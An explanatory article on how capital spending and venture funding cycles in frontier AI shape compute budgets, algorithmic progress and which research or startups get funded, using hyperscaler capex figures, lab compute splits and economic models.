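# Investment cycles in frontier AI and their effect on which research gets done

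## Who pays for AI research and what the money buys

Frontier AI research means building and studying the most capable AI models of the day, and the organisations that do it are called frontier labs. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are private companies funded by investors and by sales of their models. Others are part of much larger businesses, such as Google DeepMind at Alphabet and Meta Superintelligence Labs at Meta. The work is expensive mainly because it takes a great deal of compute, meaning computing work done on large numbers of specialised chips. Most of those chips are in data centers run by a few hyperscalers, the largest data-center operators, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Hyperscalers build computing capacity, rent much of it out, buy stakes in labs and train their own models. Microsoft, for instance, rents computing capacity to OpenAI, owns a stake in it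 and competes with it.

An investment cycle is a rise in the supply of capital to a sector followed by a contraction. Funders accept more projects on easier terms during the rise, then turn away projects during the contraction that they would have backed a year or two earlier. The term describes the supply of money, not the quality of the ideas, and cycles need not be regular. A change in one company's spending is not a cycle. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* recounts that Amazon's cloud division cut its capital spending in 2023, and that Microsoft slowed its data-center building in late 2024 and told investors to expect slower growth, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. Money continued to flow to the sector throughout.

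A cycle also differs from the long-run trend underneath it. On Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella said he expected ups and downs but thought the underlying shift was clear (Microsoft, 2026). He added that people in his position were all reading about 1873, when an American railway boom ended in a financial panic. At the end of October 2026, spending was still rising. The four large companies were telling investors to expect more spending in 2027, although Alphabet's shares had just fallen almost 13% in a day and three of the four were spending more cash than they took in.

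Such a cycle could affect research in three ways. It could speed up or slow down the field as a whole. It could change which problems and methods researchers work on. It could also change how fast people think AI is advancing, because funding influences which results researchers produce and publish, and observers judge progress by those results.

### Five sources of money

Most of the money for data centers has so far come from the profits of large companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together took in about $580 billion in cash from their operations in 2025 and spent $416 billion on capital expenditure, according to company figures collected by Platformonomics. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and their chips. The gap has since narrowed sharply. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies took in $498 billion in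 operating cash and spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on the Turkish finance site Hisse.net.

The companies' shareholders ultimately put up this money, and they expect it back over the life of the assets. Alphabet gives its servers a useful life of six years and its data centers anywhere from seven to forty. But shareholders also see the cost in quarterly reports, first as cash spent on the purchase and then as depreciation that lowers profits over later years. A research group inside Alphabet or Meta need not persuade an outside investor every year or two, but its funding depends on how well search or advertising is doing, which has little to do with its own work.

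Venture capital funds buy shares in young private companies. A fund typically runs for about ten years, so its managers need the companies to go public or be sold within that time. They expect most of their investments to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. Strategic investors are companies that invest for business reasons as well as financial ones. A cloud provider that invests in a lab may gain a large customer and early use of its models, on top of any rise in the value of its shares. Amazon (2026) booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its investments in Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, when its total net income was $30.3 billion. Microsoft booked $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake the following quarter. Gains like these usually reflect a higher valuation rather than cash received, so they can reverse.

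Lenders expect interest on fixed dates and the principal at the end, but unlike shareholders they get no share of a success. Debt therefore suits a data center with tenants far better than an experiment that may produce nothing. Meta raised $29.9 billion from bonds in 2025, which doubled its long-term debt to $58.7 billion (Meta, 2026), and Alphabet sold a 100-year bond. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), from the Italian regional outlet LaC News24, put the investment-grade bonds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued in the first nine months of 2026 at $218 billion. Some commitments work much like debt but never appear as borrowing. For example, Meta holds 20% of a separate company that owns its data centers in Louisiana. Meta will pay to use the buildings and has guaranteed the other investors' returns in case it does not renew the lease.

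Customer revenue is the fourth source. Customers expect a service that works, usually immediately, and do not care whether the supplier does research. But a lab can spend whatever they pay above the cost of serving them as it likes, without promising anybody a return on a particular project. Long contracts make this money somewhat predictable. The undelivered part of Microsoft's signed commercial contracts, for example, runs for 2.3 years on average.

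Government agencies and charitable foundations expect papers, data, trained students or progress on a problem they have picked, and they don't want their money back. A typical grant lasts three to five years. This is the only one of the five sources whose return does not depend on anyone selling anything, so it can fund work with no foreseeable product. It is also by far the smallest.

### Capital spending is not research spending

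News reports about "AI investment" mostly concern capital expenditure (capex), but a research budget is an operating expense that covers salaries, data and the compute researchers use. A company that buys chips records capex and then depreciates them, while a lab that rents the same chips records an operating expense. Adding Microsoft's capex to the research budget of a lab that rents Microsoft's machines therefore counts those machines twice.

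In 2025, Meta spent $72.2 billion on capex and $57.4 billion on research and development. Adding the two would not give Meta's spending on AI research, because the research and development line covers engineering for all of Meta's products, including headsets, and presumably includes part of the $18.6 billion of depreciation on equipment from earlier years. Capex growth is also a poor guide to growth in research spending. Capex rose by 84% in a year, while research and development rose by 31%, and that 31% covers more than AI research.

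No company publishes how much of its capital spending goes to research, but company disclosures suggest that most of it goes to serving customers, with research as one of several other uses. Microsoft's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, explained how it was divided (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Roughly half went to processors for Azure (the company's cloud service), its own applications and AI products, and its product teams' research and development, as well as to replacements for worn-out equipment. The other half went to buildings and other assets that should last fifteen years or more. By the second quarter of 2026, the share for processors had risen to about two thirds, and Hood again gave customer demand as the reason.

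Microsoft's revenue supports the same conclusion. Its cloud business took in over $214 billion in the year to June 2026, nearly 90% of it from customers other than frontier model companies. Frontier model companies paid the rest, more than $21 billion, which covered inference (running trained models for users) as well as research.

The case is less clear for other companies. Amazon reports its cloud division's capex separately. It was $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in 2025, and the rest paid for things like warehouses, trucks and satellites. Alphabet's spending supports Search, YouTube, the cloud business, and training and running AI models, and outsiders cannot separate them. The inference is weakest for Meta, which had almost no cloud business at the start of 2026 and attributed the planned growth in its capex to its Superintelligence Labs and its core business together.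 A good part of its new machines may well go to model development. Even the share of capex that goes to any AI work is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, bases its capex series on regulatory filings and notes that companies attribute the growth to AI on their earnings calls without giving the exact portion.

Capital spending still matters to research because a lab can only use chips that somebody has installed. How much of the labs' compute produces new knowledge depends on how they divide it among training, experiments and customers.

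### The size of the sums

The figures below are in billions of dollars, cover calendar years, and include equipment acquired through finance leases, which are leases so long that accountants treat them as purchases. The 2025 figures come from Platformonomics, and Meta's match its own accounts. The 2024 figures are calculated from the 2025 figures and growth rates on the same page, except Meta's, which comes from the company. The 2026 figures are the companies' October guidance, as compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Charles Fitzgerald also writes Platformonomics, so the three columns use broadly the same method.

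| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.7 | 134.7 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 52.6 | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 75.6 | 118.0 | about 170 |
| Total | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

Spending rose by 66% in 2025, and the guidance implies a further rise of 73% to 78% in 2026. Epoch AI, which also includes Oracle, estimates growth of 72% a year (90% confidence interval 66% to 78%) by fitting a curve to quarterly filings from mid-2023 to the end of 2025.

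Press totals for 2026 run from about $725 billion to $740 billion, but some companies' plans changed by more than that difference. The lower figure matches the top of the companies' April guidance, when Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) listed Microsoft at $190 billion and Amazon at $200 billion. The higher figure is the top of the October guidance. By then, Amazon had risen to $220 billion and Alphabet had raised its range, while Microsoft had fallen to $170 billion. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) gives the same October figures for Amazon and Microsoft.

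Most of the fall in Microsoft's figure came from an accounting change. In July the company raised its estimate of how long its data centers would last from 15 years to 25. Under accounting rules, that turns many of its future leases from finance leases, which count as capex, into operating leases, which do not. The change lowered the figure by about $15 billion, to about $175 billion, and Hood said the company's investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged. The last $5 billion of the fall, in October, reflected late delivery of capacity by outside suppliers. Under the definition of capex used in April, the October total would be nearer $735–755 billion.

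Companies also define capital spending differently. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease when it takes the lease on, Meta counts the repayments as it makes them, and Alphabet counts only cash purchases. These differences matter most when comparing years across two sources. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of $359 billion for 2025, $57 billion below the total in the table. Microsoft's finance leases alone, at about $29 billion, could explain half of the gap. Comparing Bloomberg's 2025 figure with the $740 billion for 2026 would suggest that spending had more than doubled, but a consistent count gives an increase of at most 78%.

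The private labs raise far less than this, though a larger share of what they raise goes to research. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025 and Anthropic a $13 billion round that September, and both have raised more since. Together the two rounds came to about an eighth of the four companies' capex for 2025. Investors also pay out large rounds in instalments, so the announced total is a poor guide to what a lab can spend in a given year. Among public funders, the US National Science Foundation, a main funder of the country's university computer science, has put its own spending on AI at roughly $700 million a year in the mid-2020s. That is a little over one percent of Meta's research and development budget for 2025. Meta's budget covers much that a university would not call research, but the difference is about eighty to one, and no plausible correction would eliminate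 it.

### Why money and progress are hard to pull apart

Spending on AI and the abilities of AI systems have both risen steeply. The spending probably explains some of the gains in ability, but visible successes also attract spending. Alphabet's capital spending, for example, began to accelerate more than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and showed that many people wanted to use language models.

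A small model makes the problem exact. Let *q* be the true promise of a research direction, *m* the money it receives and *y* the progress that observers later measure, and suppose that

*y* = *q* + *βm* + *e*,

where *β* is the effect of money, the thing one wants to know, and *e* is luck. Funders see promise only roughly, so they allocate *m* = *γ*(*q* + *u*), where *u* is their error of judgement and *γ* is how strongly they respond to what they see. Take *q*, *u* and *e* to be independent of each other. Someone who now plots progress against money for many directions, and fits a straight line, will find on average a slope of

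*β* + Var(*q*) / (*γ*[Var(*q*) + Var(*u*)]),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The added term has nothing to do with what money does. It would be there if *β* were zero and every dollar wasted. If *γ* is 1, promise and error vary equally and the true effect is 0.5, the line will have a slope of 1, twice the truth. The term also grows as the funders' errors shrink. So the better investors are at picking directions, the more the plain correlation overstates what their money achieved.

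The model leaves out a feedback loop that makes the problem worse. Next year's funders judge a direction by this year's results, which already reflect last year's money. If one of two equally promising methods happens to get more money at the start, it will produce more papers, larger experiments and better scores, which attract more money. After a few rounds the gap may be wide, and an observer would wrongly conclude from the better-funded method's stronger record that it had been the better idea.

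It is hard to tell from timing alone whether investment drives research progress or follows it, because investors often spend in anticipation of results. A third factor can also drive both. Cheaper chips, for example, improve training and strengthen the business case for building data centers.

Better evidence comes from changes in funding that are unrelated to the promise of the research. For example, late deliveries took $5 billion off Microsoft's plans in October 2026, though no one had decided that some line of research deserved less. Grant programmes allow a cleaner comparison. If an agency scores applications and funds those above a cut-off, the projects just above and just below it are nearly alike apart from the money, so researchers can compare their outcomes. Private capital seldom allows this, because investors and labs don't publish the directions they turned down.

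## How spending sets the pace of research

Spending reaches researchers as compute, in stages. A cloud company or a lab buys chips, installs them in a data center and connects it to power. The lab then divides the resulting compute among three uses. Exploratory experiments test ideas, mostly on models smaller than the one the lab plans to release. Final training runs each produce a released model. Inference serves customers and, increasingly, the lab's own staff, who use its models to write code. A bigger budget speeds up research only if it leads to more running chips and the lab assigns some of the added compute to research.

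### How labs divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, using reports by The Information and The New York Times on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and a $1 billion charge for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which would mean that OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch combined them into a total of about $5 billion for research and development (R&D), compared with about $2 billion for inference.

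Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, a large language model that OpenAI released in early 2025, it based its estimate on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives around $400 million. For other models, Epoch estimated the number of calculations in the training run and converted it into dollars. The final runs for about a year of releases came to roughly $500 million, or a tenth of spending on R&D compute. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

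These numbers are rough. The investor documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter, and they presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But the pattern also holds at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculated that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family. All of these are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

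A lab that gets more money for R&D compute therefore mostly buys more experiments. How much compute it has for R&D depends on how much its customers use. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic split their compute between the two. The OpenAI figures for 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with the total worked back from OpenAI's plan to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The full-year Anthropic figures are Epoch AI's reading of projections that leaked in December 2025. The half-year figures are based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, and on calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

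| Lab and period | Compute bill | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at least 51% | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | about $6.8 billion | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least 66% | at most 27% |

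Tom's Hardware calculated a minimum for Anthropic's R&D spending by subtracting from the total the cost of serving paying customers and a high estimate of the cost of serving free users. The remainder includes the cost of running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, so part of the "R&D" is inference.

OpenAI's research share fell as its products grew, while Anthropic's rose even though its revenue increased fourteenfold in a year. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so it could have sold some of the compute it used for research. The split between research and customer use can also change within a day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic ran training on some of its Amazon chips in the evenings and paused it during the day, when customers needed them.

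This is consistent with the evidence that hyperscalers mostly build for customers, because the frontier labs use only part of what hyperscalers build. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had under half.

### From growth in spending to growth in compute

Let *S* be what a lab spends on compute in a year and *P* the amount of computing it gets per dollar. Its compute is *C* = *S* × *P*, so from year 0 to year 1

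*C*₁/*C*₀ = (*S*₁/*S*₀) × (*P*₁/*P*₀).

The amount of computing a lab can buy equals its spending multiplied by the computing it gets per dollar. This is true by definition, but it's useful because the two factors have different causes. Spending depends on investors, customers and lenders. Computing per dollar depends on chip design, manufacturing and the rental price a lab can negotiate.

If a lab's spending triples every year and computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.4, its compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. If funders become cautious and spending grows by a factor of only 1.2, compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68, even though chips are improving just as fast. After three years, the first lab has 74 times the compute it started with, and the second has less than five times.

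OpenAI's figures give a rough check. Its compute bill grew about 2.5 times between 2024 and 2025, while Epoch estimates that its year-end capacity grew about 4.5 times. That would mean each dollar bought about 1.8 times as much computing, well above the 1.4 in the example. The 2024 bill is the least certain of these figures. If OpenAI used $1 billion of research compute that year instead of $2 billion, each dollar would have bought about 1.6 times as much.

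The simple calculation suits a lab that rents its compute. A company that buys chips keeps them for years, so a slowdown in purchases takes longer to show in its total computing capacity. Suppose the capacity it bought each year had been growing 4.2 times annually, and that growth then dropped to 1.68 times. If it retired no chips, its total capacity would still grow about 2.3 times in the first slow year and 1.9 times in the second.

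Renting compute also involves delays. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its researchers in late 2026 are largely working with compute it ordered in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments for future compute at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can leave many of these contracts only if the supplier fails to deliver, so a change in investors' mood would take a while to affect its experiments.

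### How far better algorithms depend on compute

Labs also improve their models by finding better methods. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures this improvement, doubles when researchers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. If a lab's compute grows 4.2 times in a year and its efficiency grows 3 times, it can train models as though its compute had grown 12.6 times.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main ones. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, triples each year. For the whole training process, one 2025 estimate is 3.5 times a year and a 2026 estimate is 10 times. The estimates differ partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress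 directly. Researchers usually measure it as the improvement that remains after accounting for growth in training compute, and they have only uncertain estimates of that compute for models since 2024.

If a fall in investment slowed the growth of compute, research progress should slow too, because researchers test new methods by running experiments. But they might respond by choosing their experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Economists measure how easily more of one input can make up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, while inputs with an elasticity of 0 work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

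Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the labs used far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute. But the labs' best models were also growing, and researchers may need experiments close to the size of those models. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, measuring research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The cost of each such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that estimate, adding researchers without running more large experiments would not speed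 up research.

The data can't settle which is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on press reports about OpenAI in 2024. Being wrong by the same factor every year would not matter, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the one for frontier experiments could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later wrote with others, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. It suggests that labs give teams random amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

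Cunningham and colleagues reason that if labs spend sensibly, an input's share of the research budget shows how strongly research effort responds to it. By one estimate, staff account for roughly a third of the cost of developing a model, which leaves about two thirds for compute. If experimental compute grows by a factor *E* each year and staff by a factor *L*, research effort grows by about *E*^(2/3) × *L*^(1/3). In their rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency grows at the same rate as research effort in the long run.

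In the worked case, staff doubles and compute grows 4.2 times every year, and the formula gives algorithmic progress of about 3.3 times a year. If compute growth falls to 1.68 times a year while staff keeps doubling, algorithmic progress falls towards 1.8 times. The combined growth rate of compute and algorithms then falls from about 14 times a year to about 3. It would have fallen only to 5.5 if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute. The slowdown in algorithmic progress would take years to have its full effect, and the formula assumes that each input keeps its share of the budget. If compute and staff work only in fixed proportions, the slower-growing input would determine the rate of algorithmic progress.

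Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pre-training efficiency had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier-sized runs but only 1.5 for small ones. Algorithmic progress may therefore also depend on compute because some better methods may help only in larger runs, and a lab that stopped scaling up would get little from them. Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If researchers expected less compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do.

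### Could AI models replace the missing money?

If AI models do enough of the research, progress might keep speeding up without more spending on people or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms would produce a more capable model, which would help find the next improvements. Progress would keep accelerating if each round of improvements produced a larger proportional gain than the one before.

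They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. On past data, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. From this and their estimate of the return to research, they calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point made a lab's research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. That comes to around 9% per point, below the threshold.

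The real figure for that period is probably even lower, because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them and engineering is only part of research. But the return could be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration very loose. They did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

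Better models also bring in more money, which labs spend on more compute. Investors have paid for most of this compute so far because they expect future returns, which exposes the spending to an investment cycle. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on investors. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly twice its compute bill, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that it made its first operating profit in the second quarter. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than double its annual revenue at the second-quarter rate. To pay for them, it will need much more revenue or outside money.

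### Where more money buys less speed

When suppliers can't increase output quickly, part of any extra spending goes to higher prices. If a lab triples its spending on compute while the price rises by half, it gets only twice as much compute. Anthropic already pays more for compute it needs at short notice than for capacity it orders in advance.

Memory is one scarce part. An AI processor can work only as fast as its memory supplies it with data. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, so when Denain and Wu estimated the cost of training on it, they assumed that developers achieved a smaller share of that peak speed. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use, and a new factory takes years to build. A buyer with more money can outbid others for today's output but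 can't increase it quickly.

Power also limits how fast compute can grow. OpenAI reported that its fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17 times over the same two years, so compute per unit of power rose by about a third each year. If OpenAI had been unable to get more power, its compute would have grown by only about a third a year, however much it spent on new chips.

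New power supplies are slow to arrive. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that permits, legal challenges and supply problems could delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This warning is weak evidence on its own, since companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus.

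A single lab can get around these limits by taking over existing compute. Anthropic had planned for its business to grow tenfold in 2026 but was on course for eightyfold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. It could not build data centers fast enough, so it rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis site with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, from its rival SpaceXAI. But Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* reports that the mix of chip types made the site a poor place to train models, so Anthropic is using it for inference.

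The deal gave Anthropic more compute without adding any chips to the world's supply. Labs can keep growing this way as long as others hold most of the compute. Once labs hold most of it themselves, their compute can't keep growing much faster than the world's total, which has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

Frontier labs grew their total staff two- to threefold each year between 2023 and 2025. Higher pay attracts experienced researchers, but mostly from other labs, so one lab speeds up while another slows down. It also draws students into the field, but they take years to train.

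Even with enough chips and staff, some work has to happen in order. A researcher often can't design the next experiment until the last one has finished, and GPT-4.5's final training run alone probably took between three and five and a half months. Teams working in parallel also tend to try the same ideas. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models it with an exponent, λ, on research effort. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, a lab would have to quadruple its effort to double its rate of progress.

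Spending more on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, runs into a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. This was one narrow task, and newer models may get further before they level off.

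### When spending changes the method: GPT-5

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used far more training compute than the last until GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released only months earlier. The estimate covers the final training run, and the exact figures are uncertain.

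Until 2024, according to Epoch, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later phase in which a model learns from feedback and practice tasks. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive, especially for problems that need step-by-step reasoning. Epoch estimates that a lab using these techniques could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

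OpenAI could have applied the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it chose not to because time and compute for experiments were limited. Post-training is harder to scale on a large model because each test takes longer and uses more chips. It also needs good practice tasks, which take time to write. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023, so OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

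The new techniques changed what was worth paying for, though money alone had not produced them. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run for its flagship model shrank. Judging investment by the size of final runs would therefore have wrongly suggested a cutback.

Epoch did not expect the change to last. Labs were increasing post-training compute so quickly that post-training would soon cost as much as pre-training, and each further step after that would require a much larger run. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless labs ran short of good training data or practice tasks.

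## How hot markets change which startups get funded

OpenAI could change how it trained GPT-5 without asking outsiders for approval. But a startup with an untried method has nothing to sell yet, so it must persuade investors to fund its research, usually several times before it earns anything. The market for startup funding therefore partly determines how many such companies exist and how unusual their ideas are.

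A hot market is a period when many startups get funded. Critics think investors become careless in hot markets and back weak companies or copies of last year's success. But a hot market might also be the only time when investors can afford to back an idea that will probably fail. The economists Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf developed a theory of why that could be so and tested it on two decades of American startups.

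### Paying in steps or all at once

Investors rarely give a startup all the money it will need at once. They fund one stage, look at the results and then decide whether to fund the next, which economists call staged financing. Most startups disappoint, so being able to stop early saves investors a lot of money. But the startup has to raise money again for each stage, and the next investors may be more cautious than the last. Financing risk is the risk that a sound project finds nobody to fund its next stage.

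Suppose a new method costs $10 million to test and has a 20% chance of working. If it works, the company needs another $40 million to turn it into a product, which it can then sell for $150 million. Leaving interest aside, if a second round is certain to follow a successful test, the project is worth (in millions of dollars)

0.2 × (150 − 40) − 10 = 12.

If investors hand over all $50 million at the start, and the company spends it whatever the test shows, the project is worth

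0.2 × 150 − 50 = −20.

Being able to stop is worth $32 million on average, because investors save $40 million in each of the four cases out of five where the method fails.

Let *f* be the chance that the company finds a second round after a successful test. The project is then worth 22*f* − 10, in millions of dollars. An investor who could put the same money into a safe project worth $2 million would choose the safe project once *f* fell below about 0.55. This would happen even if the method were as promising as before, because the investor would think other investors were less likely to fund the second round.

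A company with a proven method can protect itself much more cheaply. The table compares the novel project with one that has the same costs and payoff but a 90% chance of passing its test.

| Funding | Novel project (20%) | Proven project (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| In stages, second round certain | 12 | 89 |
| In stages, *f* = 0.8 | 7.6 | 69.2 |
| In stages, *f* = 0.5 | 1 | 39.5 |
| In stages, *f* = 0.4 | −1.2 | 29.6 |
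| All upfront | −20 | 85 |

Paying upfront costs the proven project only $4 million of its value, so its investors would do so once *f* fell below about 0.96. The novel project's investors would lose money by paying upfront in any market, so that project stays exposed to financing risk. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) illustrates this with energy projects. Investors can commit the whole cost of a coal plant at the start, but a new kind of biofuel refinery needs pilot and demonstration plants first, and its owners must raise money again at each stage.

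Investors could avoid the problem by promising at the start to pay the $40 million if the test succeeds. Venture investors write contracts like this, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that the contracts rarely cover more than one future round. Success on a novel project is hard to define in advance or prove in court. A new way of training AI models might do better on some tasks and worse on others, in a test too small to show which differences matter. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also assume that founders like running their companies and will keep spending whatever money they have after bad news.

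### Why investors might turn down a sound project

In this example, anybody with $40 million could turn it into $150 million after a successful test, so it is not obvious why every investor would refuse. Investors might panic or run out of money, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf wanted to show that a sound company could fail to raise money even if neither happened. In their model, capital is never scarce and investors back every project they expect to be profitable.

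Their explanation depends on the prices at which startups are sold. Larger companies buy many startups, and they offer less when they know a startup cannot raise money elsewhere. Investors who expect others to stop funding startups therefore expect lower sale prices. Investing then becomes unprofitable, so they stop too, and the expectation comes true. Without the effect on sale prices, a funding drought would only take away a startup's later chances to raise money. Investments that are worthwhile today would still be worthwhile, so investors would keep making them at every stage and nobody would have reason to expect a drought.

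The effect can be large, as in the example Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use to draw their charts. Each attempt to build the startup's business costs 100. Half of the attempts end in a sale, a fifth fail for good, and the rest need another 100 to try again. Buyers pay 300 in a hot market, when investors are funding startups like this one, and 100 in a cold market, when they are not. The market has an 80% chance of staying the same from one period to the next, and the discount rate is 10%. The startup is then worth about 23 in a hot market and about −35 in a cold one. If buyers always paid 300, it would be worth 50.

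The result depends on the gap between the two prices, which Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf chose for illustration. If buyers paid more than about 195 in a cold market, investors would fund this company in either kind of market. Some companies are good enough to get funding in any market and others are too weak to get it even in a boom, so the state of the market decides the outcome only for those in between.

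Larger reserves don't solve the problem, because an investor who reaches the next stage in a cold market faces the same poor prospects as everyone else, and money already spent is no reason to spend more. An investor is safe only with enough money never to need the market again. If a startup needs $5 million every period and the investor earns 10% per period on capital, that means setting aside $50 million for one company.

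The theory predicts that hot markets will contain more experimental startups and that the youngest companies will suffer most in a cold market, because they are the most likely to fail and so the most expensive to fund in advance. The few startups that raise money in a cold market should raise more relative to what they spend. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite anecdotes from 2009 of investors insisting that some startups take enough money to last several years.

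### Riskier startups or worse ones

Some economic research also supports the case against booms. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner argued in 2000 that inflows to venture funds raise the price investors pay for the same deals. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990 that investors may copy one another to protect their reputations, since a failure looks less foolish when others made the same bet. If either is the main effect of a boom, investors should end up with more weak companies and more imitations.

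Startups funded in a boom should fail more often whether investors lowered their standards or took bigger gambles, so failure rates can't distinguish between the two explanations. The startups that succeed should do better than usual if investors took bigger gambles, but not if they simply lowered their standards.

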